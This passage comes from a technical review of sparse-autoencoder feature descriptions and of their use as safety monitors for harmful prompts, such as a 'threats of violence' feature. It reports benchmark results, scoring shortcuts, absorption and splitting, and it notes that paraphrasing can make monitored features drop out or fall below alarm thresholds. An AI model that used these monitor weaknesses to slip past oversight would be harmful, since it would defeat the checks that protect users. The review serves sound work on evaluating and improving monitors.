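Paulo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages have little in common with the passages that activate a given feature. If a feature fires on "knife" only in threats, the random sample will probably contain no other mentions of knives, and the description "knives" could score as well as "threats of violence". As a harder test, they suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions. For feature 20,417, these might include court reports and quarrels in novels, and perhaps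 some threats that the feature misses because a neighbouring feature fires instead.

Responsiveness and purity have the same limitation as detection, because they also start from passages chosen by the feature's activity. The average precision formula includes recall, but only within the rated sample, not the corpus. Clarity comes closest to measuring a monitor's recall, since it starts from the description and checks whether the feature responds. However, a language model writes the test passages, and when asked for threats of violence, it is more likely to write "I'm going to kill you" than "Lovely kids you have, and they walk home alone".

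Boggust and colleagues report that a description that is slightly too narrow still scores well on clarity, while one that is too broad scores badly. On detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity, a description that is slightly too broad still scores well, while one that is too narrow scores badly. These four include the most widely used tests. A description that is too broad covers text on which the feature stays off, so a team that relies on it will overestimate what the feature catches.

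### Tests of the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of the same problem. A neuron fires on pictures of pets, and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so $P(D \mid F)$ is 1, the same as for the correct description, "pet". But the neuron fires on only three of the six animals, so $P(F \mid D)$ is 0.5 for "animal".

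Oikarinen and colleagues call $P(D \mid F)$ recall and $P(F \mid D)$ precision, the reverse of the usage above. They treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, whereas a safety team uses the feature to detect the described concept. When a paper on descriptions reports high recall, readers should check which definition it uses.

They then tested 18 measures on image-model and language-model units whose concepts they knew. In their extra labels test, they doubled the number of inputs labelled as examples of the concept by randomly mislabelling others. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, this halves $P(F \mid D)$, so a reliable measure should give a lower score. Balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54% of units, and AUROC for only 59%. Both scores changed when half of the correct labels were removed instead.

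Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and two that combine precision and recall at one threshold (the F1 score and intersection over union). The others failed mainly because the units rarely fired. Nearly all the measures detected the extra labels on simulated units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features usually fire far less often.

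Correlation, the measure used in simulation, passed on a uniform sample of inputs but failed on a top-and-random sample, where it dropped for only 60% of units. Top-and-random sampling makes simulation practical, but it also removes most of simulation's sensitivity to missed cases. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why GPT-4's descriptions with very high simulation scores had relatively low F1 scores in the earlier paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. That paper tested each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all text about a concept and on no other text.

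### Good scores without the description

The way a pipeline builds its test passages can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stored for an SAE on GPT-2 Small. A typical test has 20 activating passages of 17 tokens and five non-activating ones. The program cuts each activating passage around the strongest activation, which puts that activation on the middle token in 91% of cases, so the middle token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, the program chooses which positions to mark using a random-number generator that it restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every passage and almost never in the middle.

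A simple rule can exploit this by giving the answer "yes" if the middle token has a mark, without using the description or the words of the passage. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models using the descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.812.

Counting the marks works almost as well, because activating passages have 1.9 on average and non-activating ones 3.6. Chen found similar cues in other test sets:

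| Fuzzing tests | Basis of the rule | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 500 features | Middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 500 features | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Middle token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with EleutherAI's current code, 50 features | One fixed position unmarked | 0.978 | not tested |

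The Gemma passages are longer and the strongest activation can be anywhere in them, so the middle-token rule fails on them but the counting rule still works. In EleutherAI's current code, non-activating passages always have a mark at the same position. Chen also noticed that this code takes ten of its 50 test passages from the set it shows to the explainer.

In simulation tests, the order of the passages can also be a cue to a neuron's activity. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and none in the rest reached an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4 reached 0.160 using the descriptions. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it could not have used this cue.

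Chen derives a limit on what any rule that uses only the marks can score:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns in activating and non-activating passages, and TV is the total variation distance between them. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. A pipeline could remove the cue by copying the mark patterns of activating passages onto the non-activating ones. Every such rule would then score 0.5 on average. Chen has not built such a test set.

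To find out whether a scorer makes any use of the description, Chen built a simulation test without the position cue. The passages are 64-token stretches of ordinary web text for 49 features, and the strongest activation can be anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. With the real descriptions it reached a correlation of 0.331. When Chen shuffled the descriptions, so that features received the wrong ones, it reached 0.013. The best position rule shared by all features scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore do contain information about when features fire, and a scorer can use it. (These figures are correlations, so they are not comparable with the balanced accuracies in the table.)

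The comparison between 0.979 and 0.838 is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. If the marks in non-activating passages were at random positions, the middle-token rule would average 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The counting rule does not depend on the marks' positions.

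There is also little sign that the language models followed the middle-token cue. In tests of another 50 features, each of three scorers saw 16 passages where following the cue would have given the wrong answer. They accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked middle token and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked one, though 16 passages are too few to be conclusive. The scorers may have used the number of marks, since they tended to do better on features where counting marks worked better.

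Jev's average correlation was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the natural ones, although the two sets also differ in passage length and in their share of activating passages. The rankings of the 49 features on the two sets had a correlation of 0.73, and Chen's pre-specified test did not show that the cue reorders features. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could have missed a partial reordering. A stored score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, but the ranking of features may still be informative.

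### Unstable rankings and untrained models

Other choices in the pipeline do change the ranking. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly scored features of SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one thing at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer or the wording of the description. For each, they computed the intraclass correlation

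$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that a feature gets the same score every time. Near 0, one score says almost nothing about the next, and van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0. The results for Apertus-8B were:

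| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Detection scores hardly depend on the explainer or the wording, but scoring on a new draw of passages from the same corpus almost completely reorders the features. The ten or twenty features that scored best on simulation, detection or purity in one draw overlapped with the best from another draw about as much as randomly chosen features would. Averages don't show these changes. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

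Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, because a feature might behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. That does not explain the variation between draws from one corpus. The study used one scorer, one layer of each model, and at most 267 features per condition. Even so, a team that keeps only features with a detection score above a threshold is partly selecting features that scored high by chance. Scoring each feature on several draws would reduce this problem.

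Fuzzing was unreliable under all four changes, even rewording. Yet when Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation (0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). They used one set of descriptions and one set of passages, so their comparison doesn't show how much the scores would change with a new sample.

Descriptions can score highly even when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and generated and scored descriptions in the usual way. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models,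 the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and the scores were near chance.

A likely reason is that a network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on "knife", and the description "the word 'knife'" is accurate and easy to score. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

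Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models, but say that average scores fail to show it. A well-scored feature may therefore only detect particular words, in which case a safety team could do the same job with a keyword search. Paulo and colleagues' random baseline, with a median of 0.55 on fuzzing, does not rule this out, because they randomised the SAE but left the language model trained. Their baseline therefore cannot show how much of a score comes from the words alone.

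### Predicting activity and explaining it

A description can predict when a feature fires without stating what makes it fire or what it does in the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw this distinction for a newer method, in which one network turns an activation into English text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. They argue that a successful rebuild shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text is true.

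The main example is text that describes a model as believing it is being tested. Researchers at Anthropic checked such text by making prompts more or less realistic, and the measure changed as expected. But a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way.

Šekrst and Geld see a similar weakness in the scoring of ordinary feature descriptions, one that OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. A predictive test cannot distinguish the property that activates a feature from another property that usually accompanies it. Suppose feature 20,417 responds to violent verbs addressed to "you". On web pages, most such sentences are threats, so the description "threats of violence" would score well. In a chat about a video game, the feature would fire on "I'll stab you next round", and the description would no longer predict its activity.

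Finding out what a feature does requires other evidence. WeightLens, another method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, uses the weights to find tokens with unusually strong connections to the feature, then keeps only those that activate it when tested. This can show that a feature responds to a particular word, but it does not work for features that depend on context, as a real threat detector would have to.

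Experiments that change a feature can show its effect on the model's output, and their results often differ from the predictive scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether neurons have the causal effects that GPT-4's descriptions imply, and found little or no such effect even for the most confident descriptions. Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score of 0.17 means that the best setting of an SAE feature closed, on average, about a sixth of the gap between the concept's normal frequency and 100%. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between a feature's fuzzing score and how well a description of its effects explained the changed output.

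A monitor only has to recognise threats, so it can use a feature that has no effect on what the model writes. But a team that wants to suppress threats by turning a feature down needs evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, and neither detection nor fuzzing provides it.

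## False alarms and misses of a described feature

Real features fire on some harmless text and miss some of what they are meant to detect, but a team that uses feature 20,417 as an alarm for threats of violence assumes that it makes neither error. How many false alarms the team can tolerate depends on how rare real threats are.

### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90%. The detector catches 90 harmful prompts. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer needs 336 hours to check them all. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms, precision is 47% and the review takes a little over six hours.

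In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ matters far more for precision than $r$ does. In the 1% case, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Balanced accuracy barely reflects the difference between the two detectors, which score 0.945 and 0.950. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve for its image-recognition tasks, because each task has far more negative examples than positive ones. That metric also makes sense for detecting rare harms.

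A false positive rate of 0.01% is hard to reach with a feature that can raise an alarm on any token. Feature 20,417 fires on one token in 50,000. If the million prompts have 500 tokens each, it would fire about 10,000 times, and 100 harmful prompts could account for only a few hundred of those firings. Even if the rest were clustered within prompts, they would flag thousands of harmless prompts.

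### Why features fire on text that does not fit

Many false alarms come from weak activations. Templeton and colleagues chose four features with simple descriptions and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description at about 1,000 activations of each feature. The text matched well at strong activations and less well at weaker ones. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones are also on references to other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

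Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence, or to separate central examples from related ideas. The SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, or other features may interfere because their directions are not quite at right angles. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example that looks like imperfect separation, in which a broad feature spuriously activates at a low level when a narrower feature for an unrelated concept fires. Templeton and colleagues found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

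That does not help if a feature also fires strongly on a second meaning. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000 in total. The description "Socrates" could still score well if the test passages never mention Los Angeles. If a second meaning accounts for 1% of activating passages, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The second meaning may also be much more common in a monitor's traffic than in the corpus. For example, a feature that fires on threats and occasionally on butchery instructions would raise constant false alarms on a cooking site.

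To measure how well descriptions fit features, Zhang and Wang gave a language model a description and three passages, on which the feature's activation was low, medium and high, and asked it to rank them by activation. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs, the model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest, which likely include any feature for a rare harm. In both groups, the model got the order wrong more than a third of the time.

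Other false alarms come from strong activations that fit the feature's description. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. A monitor for malicious code that used one of these features would also flag a lecture on computer security.

A feature may also respond to things that usually appear alongside a concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) shows this in an SAE for an image model. The four images that most strongly activate the feature matched to "sports ball" are all tennis scenes, which suggests that the feature responds to tennis more than to balls. Similarly, a feature described as "threats of violence" based on crime reports might partly respond to police and courtroom vocabulary.

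### How often features miss matching text

Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, tested the same four features for misses. For each description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the concept's relevance to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The other three features mostly stayed off on snippets that contained their concept, including highly relevant ones, even though a single active token in the snippet counted as a detection. The brain sciences feature, for example, stayed off throughout a passage on the growth of nerve fibres that was rated 10.

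Some less obvious features detected more of the relevant snippets. A feature that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions. The feature that fired on the most transit snippets was hard to interpret and had the description "unknown", so searching the descriptions for transit would not have found it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a feature's sensitivity without using its description. They collect 15 short passages that activate the feature and have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new ones with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the feature. When they added the automatic description to the prompt, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

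The main test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. To check that the generated passages were fair tests, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which passages were generated. They judged 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

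Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tested. The true averages may be lower, because the study excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often stayed off when their own examples were shortened. These filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

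These averages look much better than Anthropic's results because the test passages differ. Tian and colleagues' passages resemble the feature's own examples, so a neuroscience feature that fires on only a narrow part of the field can still have a sensitivity of 1.0. Anthropic's snippets match the description, which may be much broader than the feature. A monitor has to catch everything that fits the description, so Tian and colleagues' figures are best read as optimistic estimates of the monitor's recall.

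### Splitting

One cause of misses is splitting, as when one "San Francisco" feature became eleven in a larger dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \theta_2 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \text{ for } j \neq l$$

where $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate a broad feature in a small SAE, and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_r$ are the sets for the narrower features that replace it in a larger one.

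In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE in which one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They detect such splits by training a probe on the best few features for a concept and then adding one more feature. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra feature as part of the split. The method needs class labels.

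A feature may also detect a concept in some languages but not others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature that fires on the English "living room" but not on its French equivalent. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages. A team therefore has to test each language its users write in.

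Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern they call sharding, in which features have nearly the same direction $d_i$ but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% fired mostly in different places. A team that has found one threat feature can look for others that cover the contexts it misses by checking the features with the most similar directions, whatever their descriptions.

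### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature stays off on some cases of its concept because a more specific feature fires instead. It happens when one concept always comes with another, as a threat of arson always comes with a threat. Suppose the model represents a threat by a direction $p$ and arson by a direction $q$, each of length one and at right angles to the other. The activation is then $p$ for an ordinary threat and $p + q$ for a threat of arson. An SAE can represent these in two ways:

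| Feature directions | Ordinary threat | Threat of arson | Sparsity charge for the threat of arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | "threat" at 1 | "threat" at 1, "arson" at 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ | "threat" at 1 | "arson" at 1.41, "threat" off | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both versions rebuild the activations exactly, but the one with absorption has a lower loss, so training favours it. The encoder only has to use $p - q$ as its vector $e_i$ to keep the general feature off for arson, since this gives 1 for an ordinary threat and 0 for a threat of arson. The feature now fires on every threat except arson, but its activating passages are all threats, so the explainer will still write "threats of violence".

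Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy SAE with four features. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned them all perfectly. The researchers then made one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases but raised no false alarms.

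They found the same effect in SAEs for real language models, using the first letter of a word as the concept because its labels are exact. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead. Its direction contains only a small part of the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of that direction as feature 6510 normally would. Switching off feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

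To measure how common this is, they look for words that a raw-activation probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features for the letter stay off. They count an absorption if one other feature clearly has the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word and its direction partly matches the probe's. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe correctly detects}}$$

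All the SAEs they tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more features or with fewer active at a time. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several features jointly absorb the general one or the general feature fires weakly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data does not reliably fix absorption either. Kim and colleagues found what looks like another case, in which one feature fires on words that begin with "sta" and another fires on "state".

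The number of features active at once also affects the balance between misses and false alarms. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) saw the same trade-off in *SynthSAEBench*, which used artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. The best SAE's features had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with class labels reached 0.97 on the same activations, so the activations contained enough information for better detection than the SAE achieved.

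### Concepts without a feature

A concept may also be too rare to have its own feature. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, a chemical element, city, animal or food whose name appeared about once in 12 million tokens had a 50% chance of having its own feature.

Searching the descriptions may not reveal that a feature is missing, because a similarity search returns the nearest matches even if none is good. Someone looking for a particular nerve agent might find "chemical weapons" and "pesticides", which would both fire on some relevant text but also on a lot of irrelevant text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that an SAE with fewer features than the model has concepts tends to mix concepts that often occur together, so an SAE that is too small can cause false alarms as well as misses.

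### Competition in TopK SAEs

TopK SAEs, such as those in *Qwen-Scope*, keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. The feature used as an alarm can therefore be zeroed when other features score higher, and a change of wording can be enough to cause this.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the effect with paraphrases. GPT-4o rewrote short texts, and people checked that the meaning had stayed the same. For each feature that was active on the original, the researchers recorded whether it was still active on the paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. These are the results for rare features, averaged over dictionary size:

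| $k$ | Rare features still active | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference. A higher limit $k$ leads to more dropouts because it moves the cutoff down to where many features have almost the same low score, and a slight change can reorder them. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a team that chose an SAE for its reconstruction would tend to get less reliable rare features.

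Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that have more active features. One likely reason is that they test each feature mainly on text like its strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that a higher $k$ allows.

How close a feature was to the cutoff largely determined whether it dropped out. In the largest TopK SAE, 94.1% of the activations nearest the cutoff disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B that has no fixed $k$. Each of its features fires when its score passes a threshold learned for that feature:

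| Score above the feature's threshold | Share lost in the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 0.0005–0.196 | 61.8% |
| 0.196–0.546 | 48.5% |
| 0.546–1.411 | 28.6% |
| 1.411–3.131 | 11.3% |
| 3.131–7.584 | 3.8% |
| 7.584 and above | 1.5% |

Weak activations are thus less stable as well as less specific.

The proposed repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the SAE's training loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)} \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)$$

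Here $x$ and $x'$ are the activations for a text and its paraphrase, and $S(x)$ is the set of features active on the original. The score of feature $i$ on the paraphrase is $a_i(x')$, and $B(x')$ is an average of the scores just below the cutoff, weighted towards the highest. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. Training raises the score on the paraphrase of each feature in $S(x)$ until it exceeds $B(x')$ by a small margin $\gamma$.

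On 856 texts not used to design the repair, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. A simpler method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all texts, quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. With the repair, the share rose less on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 92.9% to 94.6%, and fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 64.7% to 63.9%.

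The repair may also increase false alarms. In one comparison, the share of rare features that stayed active on the paraphrase rose from 69% to 76%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45% to 51%. Huang and colleagues report that false positives on unrelated text stayed low in a separate check. The repair requires training a new SAE, so it can't fix a feature in an existing catalogue.

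These figures do not directly measure a monitor's recall. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, whereas feature 20,417 fires on 0.002% of tokens. The paraphrase test on GPT-2 also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, while a monitor applies the SAE to each token.

### Thresholds and combinations of features

A team with a fixed SAE can still choose how strongly a feature must fire to raise an alarm. The five invented excerpts for feature 20,417 had peak activations from 0.7 to 9.1. A threshold of 2 excludes the excerpts about the football match and the sister who will "murder me if I'm late". A threshold of 5 also excludes the court report. But the thriller dialogue scores 9.1 and the real threat about the knife scores 6.2, so no threshold can exclude the dialogue and keep the threat. Raising the threshold also means that a prompt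 scoring just above the new value can be reworded to score below it.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that the strongest activations give the most reliable evidence of a concept, which would favour high thresholds. It also suggests that SAEs may weaken this pattern, because the sparsity penalty shrinks strong activations and may spread the evidence over more tokens. Developers therefore have to use examples with class labels to find the best threshold.

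Description scores based on yes-or-no predictions are little help in choosing an activation threshold. Zhang and Wang wrote a false description of each of 80 synthetic features, swapping its high and medium activations. Yes-or-no tests scored the correct description higher than the false one for at most 22 of the features, while their ranking test did so for all 80.

The team can also combine features. Suppose it has five features, each with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that they make their errors independently. On the million prompts from earlier, the choice of rule would have these effects:

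| Alarm rule | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen feature fires | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Any of the five fires | 92 | 4,990 | 1.8% |
| At least two of the five fire | 66 | 10 | 87% |

The last rule's estimate of ten false alarms assumes that the features fire independently. Features for related concepts often respond to the same words, so a passage from a thriller could activate several at once, and the actual number would be far higher. With real threats, splitting and absorption often leave only one of the related features firing, so requiring two would miss most of what the features catch separately. The "any" rule suits split concepts, but each extra feature adds its own false alarms.

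### Checks before deployment

Different test sets expose different errors:

| Test text | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|
| Harmless text with the vocabulary of threats, such as court reports, thrillers and game chat | False alarms from topic words |
| Text on which the feature is off but a similar feature fires | Misses from splitting or absorption, and descriptions that are too broad |
| Paraphrases and translations of known threats | Misses that depend on wording or language |
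| Threats grouped by type, such as arson, stabbing and veiled threats | Misses from splitting, absorption or a missing feature |
| A large sample of ordinary traffic | The overall false positive rate |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a test like the harder one that Paulo and colleagues suggested. For each feature, it uses up to 50 passages on which that feature is off but a similar one fires. If many of the passages selected this way for feature 20,417 are real threats, the feature has low recall. Finding false alarms requires harmless passages chosen for their content, whether or not the feature fires on them. Harmless passages that closely resemble the target are called hard negatives.

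Measuring a low false positive rate takes a large test set. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ random harmless prompts, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Measuring a true rate of 0.01% to within about 20% of its value takes about a million. A set of 1,000 prompts is enough to notice a rate of 1%, but too small to distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% reliably.

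When harm is very rare in ordinary traffic, reviewers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by reading only the prompts it flags. Measuring recall is harder because it requires known harmful examples, including some that were found without the help of any feature. If a detector catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. The team also has to set the threshold on different examples from those in the final test, or the results will overstate the detector's performance.

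A team that retrains its SAE has to repeat all these checks, because the new dictionary may not contain the same features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the amount of training data. In the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a close one-to-one match in the SAE trained on 500 million. In the SAE trained on 50 million, 29% did. After retraining, feature 20,417 could be unrelated to the old feature with that number, and even a feature with the same description, such as "threats of violence", could fire on different text.

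## Choosing features by description or by labelled examples

A team building a threat detector from an SAE with 131,000 features has to narrow them down to a few dozen, or even one. It can search or rate the features' descriptions, which requires no labelled messages. It can instead run messages labelled as threats or non-threats through the model and rank the features by how well they separate the two, ignoring the descriptions. It can also combine these methods by ranking the features first, then reading the descriptions of the top ones and keeping those that look relevant.

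When the harm is broad, descriptions alone may not narrow the list of features enough. Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read all 129,130 feature descriptions for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and it marked 11,470 of them (9%) as related to safety. A detector that raised an alarm whenever any of these features fired would probably flag nearly every message, so the team would still need a way to choose among them.

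### Descriptions against class labels in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of selection directly. The benchmark tests ways of detecting a concept in text. Its concepts are the published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. It uses 500 descriptions from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model.

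For each description, GPT-4o mini answered 72 instructions, incorporating the concept into its answers. Gemma answered another 72 instructions normally. These 144 examples form the training set. A separate test set of about 72 examples also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banks and loans, a hard negative might mention a river bank.

The description-based detector is the feature with the given description. A second detector, SAE-A, is also a single feature, but Wu and colleagues chose it using class labels. They took each feature's highest activation on each training example, used these values to compute the feature's AUROC, and kept the feature with the highest AUROC, regardless of its description.

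Two other detectors work on raw activations. One is a probe, and the other is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones:

$$w = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

The score of a token is then $w \cdot x$. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on word counts alone (a "bag of words") and asked a language model to rate how strongly each text expressed the concept. These are the average AUROCs:

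| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Raw-activation probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Language model's rating | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A (feature chosen with class labels) | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
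| Feature with the description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

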